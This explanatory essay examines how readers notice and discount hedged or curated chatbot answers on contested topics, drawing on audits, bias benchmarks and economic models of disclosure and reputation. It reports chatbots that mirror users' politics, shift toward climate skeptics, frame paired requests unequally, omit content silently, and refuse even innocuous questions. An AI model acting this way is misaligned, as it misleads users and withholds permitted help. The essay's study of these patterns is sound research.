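# How people detect and discount visibly curated answers from AI systems

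## What is a visibly curated answer, and what would it mean to discount one?

An AI system's answer is curated when a policy about the topic has shaped its content or wording beyond what the evidence alone would call for. Companies that build chatbots write rules for sensitive topics, and those rules can lead a chatbot to hedge, present two sides together, add a disclaimer or decline to answer. Curation is visible when readers can recognize it in the text. The worry is that readers who notice it will discount the answer, giving it less weight because of what they believe about its source. They might discount only that answer, or also the chatbot's answers to their other questions.

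Suppose a student types: "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs, and should it be raised?" Six invented replies cover most of the range.

- Flat assertion: "Yes, it costs jobs, and no, leave it where it is."
- Calibrated hedge: "A small rise probably costs few jobs or none. A large one could cost more. For a $15 federal minimum, one official US estimate from 2019 was 1.3 million people out of work, with a two-thirds chance that the true figure lay between about zero and 3.7 million. Whether higher pay for the others is worth that depends on how you weigh the winners against the losers."
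- Stock disclaimer: "The minimum wage is a complex and sensitive topic. As an AI, I don't take political positions. Please consult a range of sources."
- Two balanced paragraphs: "Supporters say that a higher minimum lifts families out of poverty and makes staff stay longer. [New paragraph] Opponents say that it prices young and unskilled workers out of a job."
- Refusal: "I can't help with that question."
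- Silent omission: "A higher minimum wage raises the pay of most low-wage workers and lifts some families out of poverty. It can also reduce staff turnover, which helps employers."

The figures in the calibrated hedge are real. They come from *The Effects on Employment and Family Income*, an analysis by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on budgets. The silent omission also contains nothing false, but a reader new to the subject would take it for a full answer and never learn that some workers may lose their jobs. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, calls this kind of reply partial compliance, which offers something general and shows no sign of refusal. If partial compliance works as intended, readers won't notice that the answer is curated.

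### A question of fact and a question of value

The student has asked two things at once, and people disagree about both.

On the factual half, the Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* reports that many studies find little or no effect on jobs and many others find substantial losses. Reviews disagree about which result most of the research supports. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* reaches the conclusion in its title, while UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) features a review by David Neumark and Peter Shirley in which most of the research shows lower employment. The two summaries may disagree less than they seem to, since a study that finds a small loss can be counted on either side.

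Newer studies still disagree. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimated that California's 2024 law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent. A standard comparison with other places implies that jobs fell by 0.19 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages, or a little over 1 percent in all. After reweighting the comparison group to match California's earlier path, Dube got 0.04, which is close to zero. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed two prominent findings of no job loss with the same research design and data sources and found losses. Much of their case against one of the two is that it measured jobs as a share of each state's population. In those data, population also falls after a minimum-wage rise, so the share can hold steady while jobs disappear.

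No choice of denominator will settle whether to raise the minimum wage. In 2013 the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets asked a panel of economists separately about the effect of a $9 federal minimum and about whether it was good policy. Asked whether it would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34 percent agreed, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain. Asked whether it would be a desirable policy, 47 percent agreed and 11 percent disagreed. The comments are more useful than the totals because they show that economists hedged both about the size of the effect and about what to value. David Cutler of Harvard hesitated over the word "noticeably" in the first question. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote that the answer to the second depends on one's social welfare function, meaning the rule by which one weighs some people's gains against other people's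 losses.

Voters are also divided on both questions. In the Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026), 42 percent of registered voters said raising the minimum wage reduces the number of jobs, and 34 percent said it does not. They split 44 to 43 on whether higher minimum pay matters more than extra entry-level jobs.

### Four reasons for a guarded answer

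An answer is guarded if it hedges, balances, softens or withholds. A chatbot may give a guarded answer because the model is unsure, having learned from too little material or from material that conflicts. Experts may disagree, so the model can describe the field accurately and still have no single figure to offer. People may differ in values, and research cannot settle whether a cashier's raise outweighs a dishwasher's lost job. Or the developer may want caution, for instance because a plain answer on a partisan topic could bring complaints or push a very large number of readers the same way.

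Of these, only the developer's caution clearly makes an answer curated. A hedge that matches the spread of the estimates reflects the evidence. Answers that depend on values are harder to classify. A chatbot cannot work out what to recommend from evidence alone, but an economist with the same knowledge might well offer an opinion in casual conversation, and a rule against offering one is a policy about the topic.

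An AI model might write "Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect jobs" for any of four reasons. A model with little information could use the sentence as a safe fallback, while a well-informed model could write it because it is true. The sentence could also turn a question about fairness into one about research, or a developer could have trained the model to write it whenever the topic comes up. The wording is the same in all four cases, so a reader who has only the wording must guess the reason.

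Researchers who sort guarded answers face a similar problem. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, gives three grounds for a language model to hold back: the question has no good answer, the model's confidence is too low, or the question or the reply conflicts with human values. A user of an ordinary chat window sees none of these conditions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) works from the text instead and rates hedging from 1 (a direct argument) to 5 (no discernible position). It counts opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty all as hedging. The calibrated hedge, which reports a range of estimates, and the two balanced paragraphs, which report what two camps say, could therefore both score a 4.

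Sometimes the chatbot gives a reason for refusing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by the reason that appears in the text: none, a lack of capacity ("I don't have the data"), a policy ("my guidelines don't allow it") or ethics ("it would be wrong to say"). They built the scheme for harmful requests, but it fits the student's question well enough. Citing incapacity places responsibility on the system, citing policy places it on the company's rules, and citing ethics places it on the person who asked. Training shapes the stated reason too, so "I don't have the data" may be true or may be a polite cover for a rule.

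### Trust, credibility, reliance and persuasion

"People will trust it less" can mean at least four things, and experiments measure them in different ways.

Trust is an attitude. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (the abbreviation stands for explainable AI), take their definition from John Lee and Katrina See, for whom trust is the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour: the user acts on what the system says, and an observer can record it. One measure, from the study of advice-taking, is the weight of advice:

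weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the student first guesses that a $15 minimum would put 3.3 million people out of work, reads the chatbot's estimate of 1.3 million and settles on 2.3 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the student ignored the chatbot and 1 if the student adopted its figure.

Credibility is a judgement about whether to believe a source or a message, a concept that comes from 1950s research on human communicators. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) divides it into at least two parts: competence, which is whether the source is able to give valid statements, and trustworthiness, which is whether it is willing to. (Philosophers use "trustworthiness" more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person is both competent and willing.) The distinction matters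 for guarded answers because a reader who thinks the model is unsure doubts its competence, while a reader who suspects a company rule doubts its willingness. A hedge might lower ratings of competence and raise ratings of trustworthiness, and an average of the two could then show no change.

Huschens and colleagues also distinguish between the credibility of a source, a channel, and a single message. A reader can find one reply about wages unconvincing without trusting the chatbot any less.

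Persuasion is influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) both use the word to cover manipulation as well as honest argument from evidence. Deliberate silent omission is arguably closer to manipulation, since it works only while the reader does not know that something is missing. Researchers typically measure persuasion by asking people what they believe after reading something, then comparing their answers with what they believed before or with the beliefs of people who read something else. The weight of advice relates to both persuasion and reliance, because a person who revises an estimate has changed a belief and used the advice.

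These four can change independently. A student with an essay due at midnight may think the chatbot evasive and paste in its figures anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note more generally, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Another student may find the chatbot honest and competent but keep a firm view on wages that she has held for years. Scharowski and colleagues point out that workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task all affect reliance, whatever the user's attitude. So if an experimenter adds a stock disclaimer to the calibrated hedge, trust ratings could fall while the weight of advice stays at 0.5. The experimenter would then find harm in the questionnaire but not in the estimates.

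Relying less on an answer is sometimes appropriate. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so discounting an answer because of a silent omission would be good judgement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust a machine, because it has no intentions towards anyone. A curated answer complicates that conclusion, because the company behind it does have intentions. A student who concludes that the model does not know the answer will probably be disappointed, but one who concludes that the company told it not to say may feel something closer to betrayal.

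### Three steps, and what would count against each

The claim that visible curation damages an AI system's credibility has three steps. Users notice the curation, they discount the answer, and they then discount the system's other answers too, which is called spillover.

Noticing curation takes more than seeing that an answer is cautious. A refusal is obvious, but readers differ in whether they attribute it to a policy or to ignorance. To test whether people notice subtler curation, an experimenter can show them trimmed and untrimmed answers and ask which ones somebody steered. If 60 percent call the trimmed answer steered and 55 percent say the same of the untrimmed one, only the 5-point difference reflects detection, and the rest is general suspicion. Equal rates would be evidence that people don't notice the curation.

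A test of discounting has to keep the content fixed. Readers can be randomly assigned to see the 1.3 million estimate either alone or under a stock disclaimer. If both groups give the estimate the same weight, the disclaimer has caused no discounting. Comparing the flat assertion with the two balanced paragraphs would not work, because the balanced paragraphs offer no conclusion, so we would expect even a reader who fully trusts the source to change their mind less. Comparing readers who happened to notice the curation with readers who did not is also inadequate, because people who already distrust AI companies may notice more and believe less, whatever the answer says. A refusal makes no claim that readers could discount, so any harm it does to belief has to show up in how they treat other answers.

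A test for spillover therefore has to show everyone the same second answer, but from systems with different records. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) uses a design of this kind. Participants judged definitive answers from a system that never refused, or from one that refused at a low or a high rate, with or without explanations. Equal ratings across those systems would be evidence against spillover, and higher ratings for the system that refuses would be stronger evidence against it. Higher ratings could occur because people might reason that a system that sometimes declines must have good grounds when it answers.

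The scope of the discount also matters. After an evasive reply about wages, the student might doubt the chatbot on rent control, immigration, or how long to boil an egg. If the student doubted its answers about immigration but not about boiling an egg, the claim that people discount everything the system says would be false, but the narrower claim that they discount its answers on political topics could still be true.

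## How do today's chatbots handle contested questions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their chatbots to describe disagreements on contested questions fairly and not volunteer an opinion. Their chatbots behave less alike than these shared aims suggest. When a 2026 audit asked six systems whether abortion should be legal, one took a position almost every time and another never did. Some also gave different answers to different people.

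### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, users must explicitly ask to change some defaults, while context is enough to change others (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Objectivity seems to be one of the defaults that users must explicitly ask to change. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz lists it as a "user-level" rule in an earlier version, which means only an explicit request can override it.

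In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity remained the default. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and developers can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one merely by guessing what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

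OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company turned this aim into a score. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions running from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
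- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

Chatbots lose points both for giving opinions and for refusing to answer, so the safest reply to the student's question about raising the minimum wage is a summary of different views. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, and that charged liberal questions made answers less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

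Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out the company's aims for how Claude discusses politics. Claude should not volunteer political opinions. It should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that the people who hold them would recognize, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude toward these aims by rewarding traits such as answering so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal, and discussing abortion or gun control without taking sides. Anthropic also uses a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation on Claude.ai. Other companies that build products on Claude don't have to meet these standards.

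The two companies differ most on opposing views. OpenAI marks an answer down for leaving out a legitimate perspective, unless the user asked for only one side. Anthropic counts how often a model includes counterarguments, even in a persuasive essay the user requested, but keeps this count separate from its main score. The companies largely agree on refusals, which both record as a form of bias. So both ask for something closer to the two balanced paragraphs in the minimum-wage example, not the stock disclaimer or the flat refusal.

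xAI, which makes Grok, has a more openly political history. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, recounts that its leaders presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots they considered too "woke." In 2023, after an early audit found that Grok leaned left, they promised to make it more neutral. By 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

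US politics gave the companies a reason to advertise neutrality. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its even-handedness results as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI." The administration wanted AI free of ideological bias, but according to the essay *AI's Political Architecture* it offered no guidance on how to define or measure such bias. That left the companies to choose their own measures. The essay also objects that the companies graded their own chatbots, OpenAI with a GPT model and Anthropic mainly with a Claude model, and that AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are politically slanted.

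### Who gets an answer

Timoneda's September 2026 audit comes from outside the companies. It tests AI systems directly but measures only what they write, not how readers interpret it.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, the user chatted for seven turns and revealed a view on a topic, ranging from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. The user then asked a test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and twice requested a straight answer. In a comparison group, the user asked without revealing anything first. The contested topics were abortion and Catalan independence, the settled ones were climate change and Nazism, and pineapple on pizza was included as a topic with nothing at stake.

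Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the replies. They counted a reply as a refusal whenever the system expressed no view of its own, even if it gave a long, informative account of both sides. The table shows the percentage of refusals among replies to users who had first talked about the topic.

| System | Abortion | Climate change | Nazism | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
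| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 0 | 1 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100 | 16 | 0 | 27 |

(The pizza column covers only the first reply to the test question. The others pool that reply with the two that followed under pressure.)

Timoneda concludes that chatbots hold back on politics because of policy, not inability, since the same systems will take a side on pizza. The argument is convincing for Claude and Grok, which declined most of the time on abortion but almost never on pizza. It is weaker for Mistral, which declined more than half the time even on pizza.

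A system does not always handle one contested topic the way it handles another. Claude declined 96 percent of the time on Catalan independence, much as it had on abortion, whereas DeepSeek answered most users and leaned towards each user's side.

Gemma's 100 percent is easy to see within a single conversation. Gemma began with long answers covering both sides and, when pressed, wrote that the question has no objective answer. Users might see this as honest or evasive, but they would know not to expect a verdict. Claude's pattern is harder to see because it took a position in 35 percent of its replies to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of replies to everyone else. A liberal user who got a polite refusal could not tell that some conservatives had received an answer.

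### Answers that move with the user

Timoneda calls the shift of an answer towards the user's apparent side "mirroring," and measures it with a regression:

stance = a + b × identity + c × pressure

For abortion, stance runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Identity runs from −2 for a strongly conservative user to +2 for a strongly liberal one, and pressure is the number of times the user has pushed for a straight answer. The mirroring figure, b, is the number of points the answer moves for each step on the identity scale. If b is zero, the answer doesn't change with the user's politics.

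For GPT-5.5, the slope b was 0.79. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases (an average score of 8.40) and offered strongly conservative users a compromise (4.82). With no information about the user, its average was 6.79. DeepSeek's slope was steeper, at 1.53, and its answers ranged from 8.21 for strongly liberal users to 0.09 for strongly conservative ones.

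The GPT result is the most secure because GPT nearly always answered. Claude's slope of 0.30 rests on 65 replies out of a possible 750. Timoneda tested the slopes by filling in every refused reply with whichever extreme would weaken the slope most. GPT's slope remained positive, at 0.32, but the slope for every other system on abortion could then be either positive or negative. The scores also depend on AI judges, two of which graded their own output. Timoneda repeated the analysis with each judge alone and got the same main results. A human coder checked 700 of the judgements and was within one point of the judges 78 percent of the time.

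Some mirroring happened before anyone asked the question. By the last of the statements in which users described their views, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 on the abortion scale for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems then declined about three-quarters of the direct questions. A user who noticed the refusal and thought "it won't take sides" would have missed the side it had already taken. (This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it deserves a little less weight than the rest.)

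On settled topics, most systems kept the same position whatever the user believed, and all six condemned Nazism to sympathizers and neutral users alike. The exceptions were on climate change. Grok's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 for strong skeptics. About a quarter of its replies to skeptics sided with them outright. Gemma stayed close to the consensus whenever it took a position, but it took one with skeptics only about half the time.

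Neither OpenAI's rules at the time of the audit nor Anthropic's post covers users whose politics the model has inferred. OpenAI's October 2026 rule against acting on guessed preferences comes closer to covering them. GPT-5.5's behaviour on abortion would seem to break that rule, since the users had stated opinions but had not asked for agreement.

Any of this can change with a new release. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. The answers changed more than the overall averages, which were 5.10 and 4.72 with refusals counted as a neutral 5. When Grok 3 did answer strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Users could have noticed this change only if they had kept their old conversations.

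### What paired requests reveal

Timoneda looked for unequal treatment by varying the user. An experimenter can also keep the user constant and vary the request, asking a chatbot to argue for one side and then, in the same words, for the other. The experimenter then compares the two replies, since either might look fine alone.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. When asked to attack Christianity, the model wrote a numbered list of harms, from abuse and cover-ups to political authoritarianism. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, offered to criticize particular doctrines or movements, and added reminders that Muslims are diverse. Someone who read only the second reply could reasonably find it careful and decent, because the unequal treatment is visible only when the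 two replies are compared.

They built 1,000 such pairs from 50 matched subjects, including socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. An AI judge read each pair of replies together and scored how evenly the model had framed the two subjects, checking for differences such as a caveat in only one reply. It also scored each reply separately for helpfulness. They needed both scores because a model could appear balanced by hedging until its replies were useless, or score well on helpfulness by slanting each reply toward whatever the user asked it to argue.

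They also ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests on newer models. In the table, "even-handedness" is the percentage of those pairs in which the model treated both sides comparably. "Opposing views" is how often the model added hedges or counterarguments when asked for one side. The last column is the framing score from their own 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Opposing views | Even framing |
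|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 8 | 37 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 1 | 37 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 3 | 42 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82 | 7 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 10 | 30 | 25.2 |

Claude refused 3 percent of requests in one study and 92 percent in Timoneda's audit. The model versions differ slightly, but the gap is probably mainly due to the studies asking for different things. Claude will usually write the case for either side when asked, but it usually won't say which side it favours. GPT-5.5 rarely declined either kind of request.

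Three models scored about 90 percent on even-handedness but about 40 percent on framing. A model can give both sides the same length and effort and still put all the caveats in one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the more dimensions a test covers, the fewer models will pass it. In its own November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Grok's drop from 96 to 53 percent between the two studies may be partly due to a change in the model, but the studies also used different graders and settings.

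Perfect symmetry isn't always the right target either. The 50 pairs include the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*, two newspapers that differ in more than their politics. If an honest writer would find more to criticize in one than in the other, the framing score records some accurate criticism as bias.

Instructions to be balanced can make curation easier to see. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness prompt that Anthropic uses on its website. With the prompt, even framing rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent as many fully helpful replies became only partly helpful. In effect, the prompt reduced some unequal treatment that users could hardly detect but added some caution that they could notice.

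Chatbots may not have to trade helpfulness for balance. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. For the prompts meant to teach balance, they multiplied a score for balanced framing by a score for helpfulness, so that noncommittal answers earned little reward. Balanced framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, both higher than for any of the commercial models they tested. AI judges assigned these scores, and nobody asked users whether they trusted the retrained model more.

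### What a single user can see

Anyone can notice a refusal, a stock disclaimer or a conspicuous balance of sides in a chatbot's reply. But readers can't tell from one reply whether the chatbot is mirroring them, or whether it would have left out a caveat for the other side. The student with the minimum-wage question could check for unequal treatment by opening two fresh chats, asking for the case for a rise in one and the case against in the other, and comparing the replies. To check for mirroring, the student would have to pose as a conservative in one chat and a liberal in the other. Probably very few people do either. Even those who did would have only one pair of replies to compare, and replies vary from run to run.

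Side-by-side comparison can also miss curation. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request. This resembles partial compliance, and the grader missed it even with both replies to compare. So the curation users can discount is mostly the open kind, and a chatbot that says plainly that it won't take sides may lose more trust than one that quietly agrees with everybody.

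## When is it reasonable to discount a guarded answer?

A chatbot that openly declines to take sides may lose trust, but whether it deserves to depends on what a reader can learn from a hedge. If a doctor says "it could be several things" because the scan is unclear, the patient learns something, but not if the doctor says it to everybody. A patient who hears it once can't tell which is the case, but can still use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much weight to give it.

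Economists developed most of the theory here to explain sellers, advisers and newspapers, so applying it to chatbots is an extension. The probabilities in the worked examples are invented.

### What one hedge is worth

Suppose the evidence is divided on 40% of sensitive factual questions and clearly favours one side on the rest. A candid chatbot hedges only when the evidence is divided, while a cautious one hedges on every sensitive question. The reader doesn't know which kind they are using, and thinks it is cautious with probability c.

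Take c = 0.5 and imagine 100 such questions. On the 40 where the evidence is divided, the reader sees a hedge from either kind of chatbot. On the other 60, the reader sees a hedge only if the chatbot is cautious, which adds 30 more. So 40 of the 70 hedges reflect divided evidence, or 57 percent. For any value of c:

probability that the evidence is divided, given a hedge = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6c)

If the reader is sure the chatbot is candid (c = 0), this comes to 1, and the reader can treat the hedge as a report on the state of the research. If the reader is sure it is cautious (c = 1), this comes to 0.4, which is what the reader believed before asking, so the hedge gives the reader no information. The result never drops below 0.4, so this example doesn't support the conclusion "they're hedging, so the evidence must really be one-sided."

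The reader can fully believe a flat assertion here, however high c was beforehand, because only a candid chatbot makes one, and only when the evidence is clear.

### How the doubt spreads

A hedge is also evidence about which kind of chatbot the reader is using. Of the 70 hedges in the example, 50 come from the cautious kind and 20 from the candid kind, so seeing one raises the probability that the chatbot is cautious from 0.5 to 50/70, or about 0.71.

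Now the reader asks about a new topic. Suppose there is again a 0.4 probability that the evidence is divided, and a cautious chatbot treats the topic as sensitive with probability s. If it doesn't, it answers as a candid chatbot would. When the chatbot hedges on this topic, the probability that the evidence is divided is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6sc). The table gives this probability for a reader who has not seen the first hedge and for one who has.

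| Second topic | s | Without the first hedge (c = 0.5) | After the first hedge (c = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sensitive, such as boiling an egg | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Occasionally sensitive | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Always sensitive | 1 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The difference between the last two columns is spillover, and a perfectly rational reader would show it. It is fairly small (5 points in the middle row) and disappears where the reader is sure that no policy applies. It also affects only hedges, so the reader should believe a flat answer to the second question as fully as before.

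The probability that the chatbot is cautious rises with each hedge, reaching 0.86 after hedges on two separate sensitive questions and 0.94 after three. One plain answer on a sensitive question would bring it down to zero, because a cautious chatbot never gives one. Real chatbots are less consistent, so a plain answer should restore much of the reader's confidence but not all of it.

### Adding a chatbot that slants

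The example so far makes confident answers look too reliable, because no chatbot in it asserts anything false. Suppose the evidence clearly favours "yes" with probability 0.3 and clearly favours "no" with probability 0.3. The reader now allows for three kinds of chatbot: candid (probability 0.4), cautious (0.4), and slanted (0.2). The slanted kind answers "yes" to every sensitive question because its developer prefers that side.

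The reader gets a "yes" from a candid chatbot with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and from a slanted one with probability 0.20. A candid "yes" is always correct, but a slanted "yes" is correct only with probability 0.3, by luck. The chance that the evidence favours "yes" when the reader sees that answer is therefore (0.12 + 0.3 × 0.20) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.56. Without slanted chatbots, it would be 1. The reader can still fully believe a "no", because slanted chatbots never give that answer.

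In this case, a slanted chatbot never hedges, so a single earlier hedge shows that the chatbot isn't slanted and makes a later "yes" fully believable again. Readers therefore have good reason to trust plain answers more when they come from a system that sometimes holds back.

But that works only if the chatbots that hedge are not the ones that slant their answers. Suppose instead that the reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be candid or managed, and that a managed chatbot hedges on 80% of sensitive questions and answers "yes" to the rest, whatever the evidence. At the start, a "yes" is correct with probability 0.72. One hedge raises the probability that the chatbot is managed from 0.5 to 0.67. The reader then has reason to doubt its assertions too, because the next "yes" is correct with probability only 0.60.

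So a reader deciding whether a hedge should damage a chatbot's plain answers needs a view on whether companies that hedge also slant. Timoneda's audit gives some reason to think they can go together, since DeepSeek and Mistral did both on abortion. (They leaned towards whichever side the user was on, though, and not towards one that the developer had picked.)

### When silence is bad news

In these examples a hedge is never evidence for one answer over the other, but another line of theory always treats silence as very strong evidence of the worst possibility.

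*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it exactly, state it vaguely or keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller keeps quiet, a buyer can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have claimed "at least three." In the same way, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller stated. Sellers who understand this gain nothing by being vague, so they disclose everything.

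Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, the seller with the most to gain from misleading people. But it assumes that the seller knows the quality, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers can check the claim afterwards for free. Buyers can check the weight of a diamond, but they can't check a claim like Grossman's example, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," because nobody has settled what "best" means.

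Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion using a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism," assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that these assumptions are strong, since in effect the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

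A chatbot user can't verify that, and the chatbot may not know the answer, so not every guarded answer should be treated as a sign that it is hiding something. Milgrom suggested exploring the case of a seller who may not know by letting the amount of data vary without the buyer seeing it. Suppose a smaller box holds one to five apples, each number equally likely, and the seller has looked inside only half the time. A seller who has seen three or more will announce it, while one who has seen one or two will keep quiet and pass for a seller who never looked. The buyer should then expect about 2.6 apples from a silent seller, rather than the one apple they would expect if every seller had looked. Buyers should therefore judge silence less harshly when some sellers really don't know.

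In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported, which is a milder inference than assuming the worst about everything left out. This version seems closer to reading a chatbot's answer about minimum wages, which has to leave out most of the research even when nobody is steering it.

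The inference also needs a motive with a known direction. A seller wants a high price, but a developer who wants to avoid complaints has no single answer to push, and a rule that covers a whole topic produces the same hedge whatever the evidence. A hedge is more informative if the rule is selective. In the earlier example of sensitive questions, the evidence is divided with probability 0.4 and favours each side with probability 0.3. If a chatbot hedges only when the evidence is divided or favours the side that would embarrass the company, a hedge rules out the comfortable answer and raises the probability of the embarrassing one from 0.30 to 0.43. A reader who knows about this rule is right to treat the hedge as a hint.

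### Why an honest adviser might hold back

Unlike the apple seller, who meets the buyer once, a chatbot has users who come back, and a source that expects to be consulted again has a reputation to protect.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Promises don't help, because only the person's actions show whether they are reliable. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, but they can eventually benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built. An AI system's long run of correct answers about cooking and spreadsheets is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that it can be trusted, particularly when the company has more at stake in the next question.

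In Sobel's model, the untrustworthy source wants the opposite of what the listener wants, and an honest source loses nothing by telling the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) assumes a different kind of untrustworthy source and shows that an honest one can lose by telling the truth. Its example is a social scientist advising a policy maker. She is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. A racist would oppose the policy too, so if she advises against it, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other matters. If she cares enough about those other matters, she has a reason to recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

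The formal version has two rounds. In each, the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an adviser sees a signal that is right more often than not. The adviser reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker, who acts and then learns the truth. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants. A bad adviser always wants the decision maker to lean towards 1, and everybody knows this.

Bad advisers must therefore say "1" more often than good ones. If they didn't, saying "1" wouldn't harm anyone's reputation, and bad advisers would say it all the time. So saying "1" always lowers an adviser's reputation and saying "0" always raises it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

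To see how unfair this can be, suppose the decision maker starts out thinking the adviser is good with probability 0.5. Signals are right three times in four, good advisers report honestly, and bad ones always say "1." By Morris's formulas, the probability that the adviser is good falls to 0.43 after a correct "1" and to 0.20 after an incorrect one. It rises to 1 after a "0," even an incorrect one. For a chatbot that people suspect of a pro-business slant, "this will eliminate jobs" would be a "1," and the chatbot would lose credibility for writing it even if the prediction proved correct.

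Morris proves that if future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, the first round of advice conveys no information about the question or the adviser. Good advisers start to say "0" even when their own signal is "1." Listeners then learn less from "0," which makes the next false "0" less harmful and so more tempting. Bad advisers find that nobody believes their "1" and that saying it harms them more than before, so they stop saying it too. Developers may be close to this case, because any one answer matters little to a company that depends on people coming back for millions of others.

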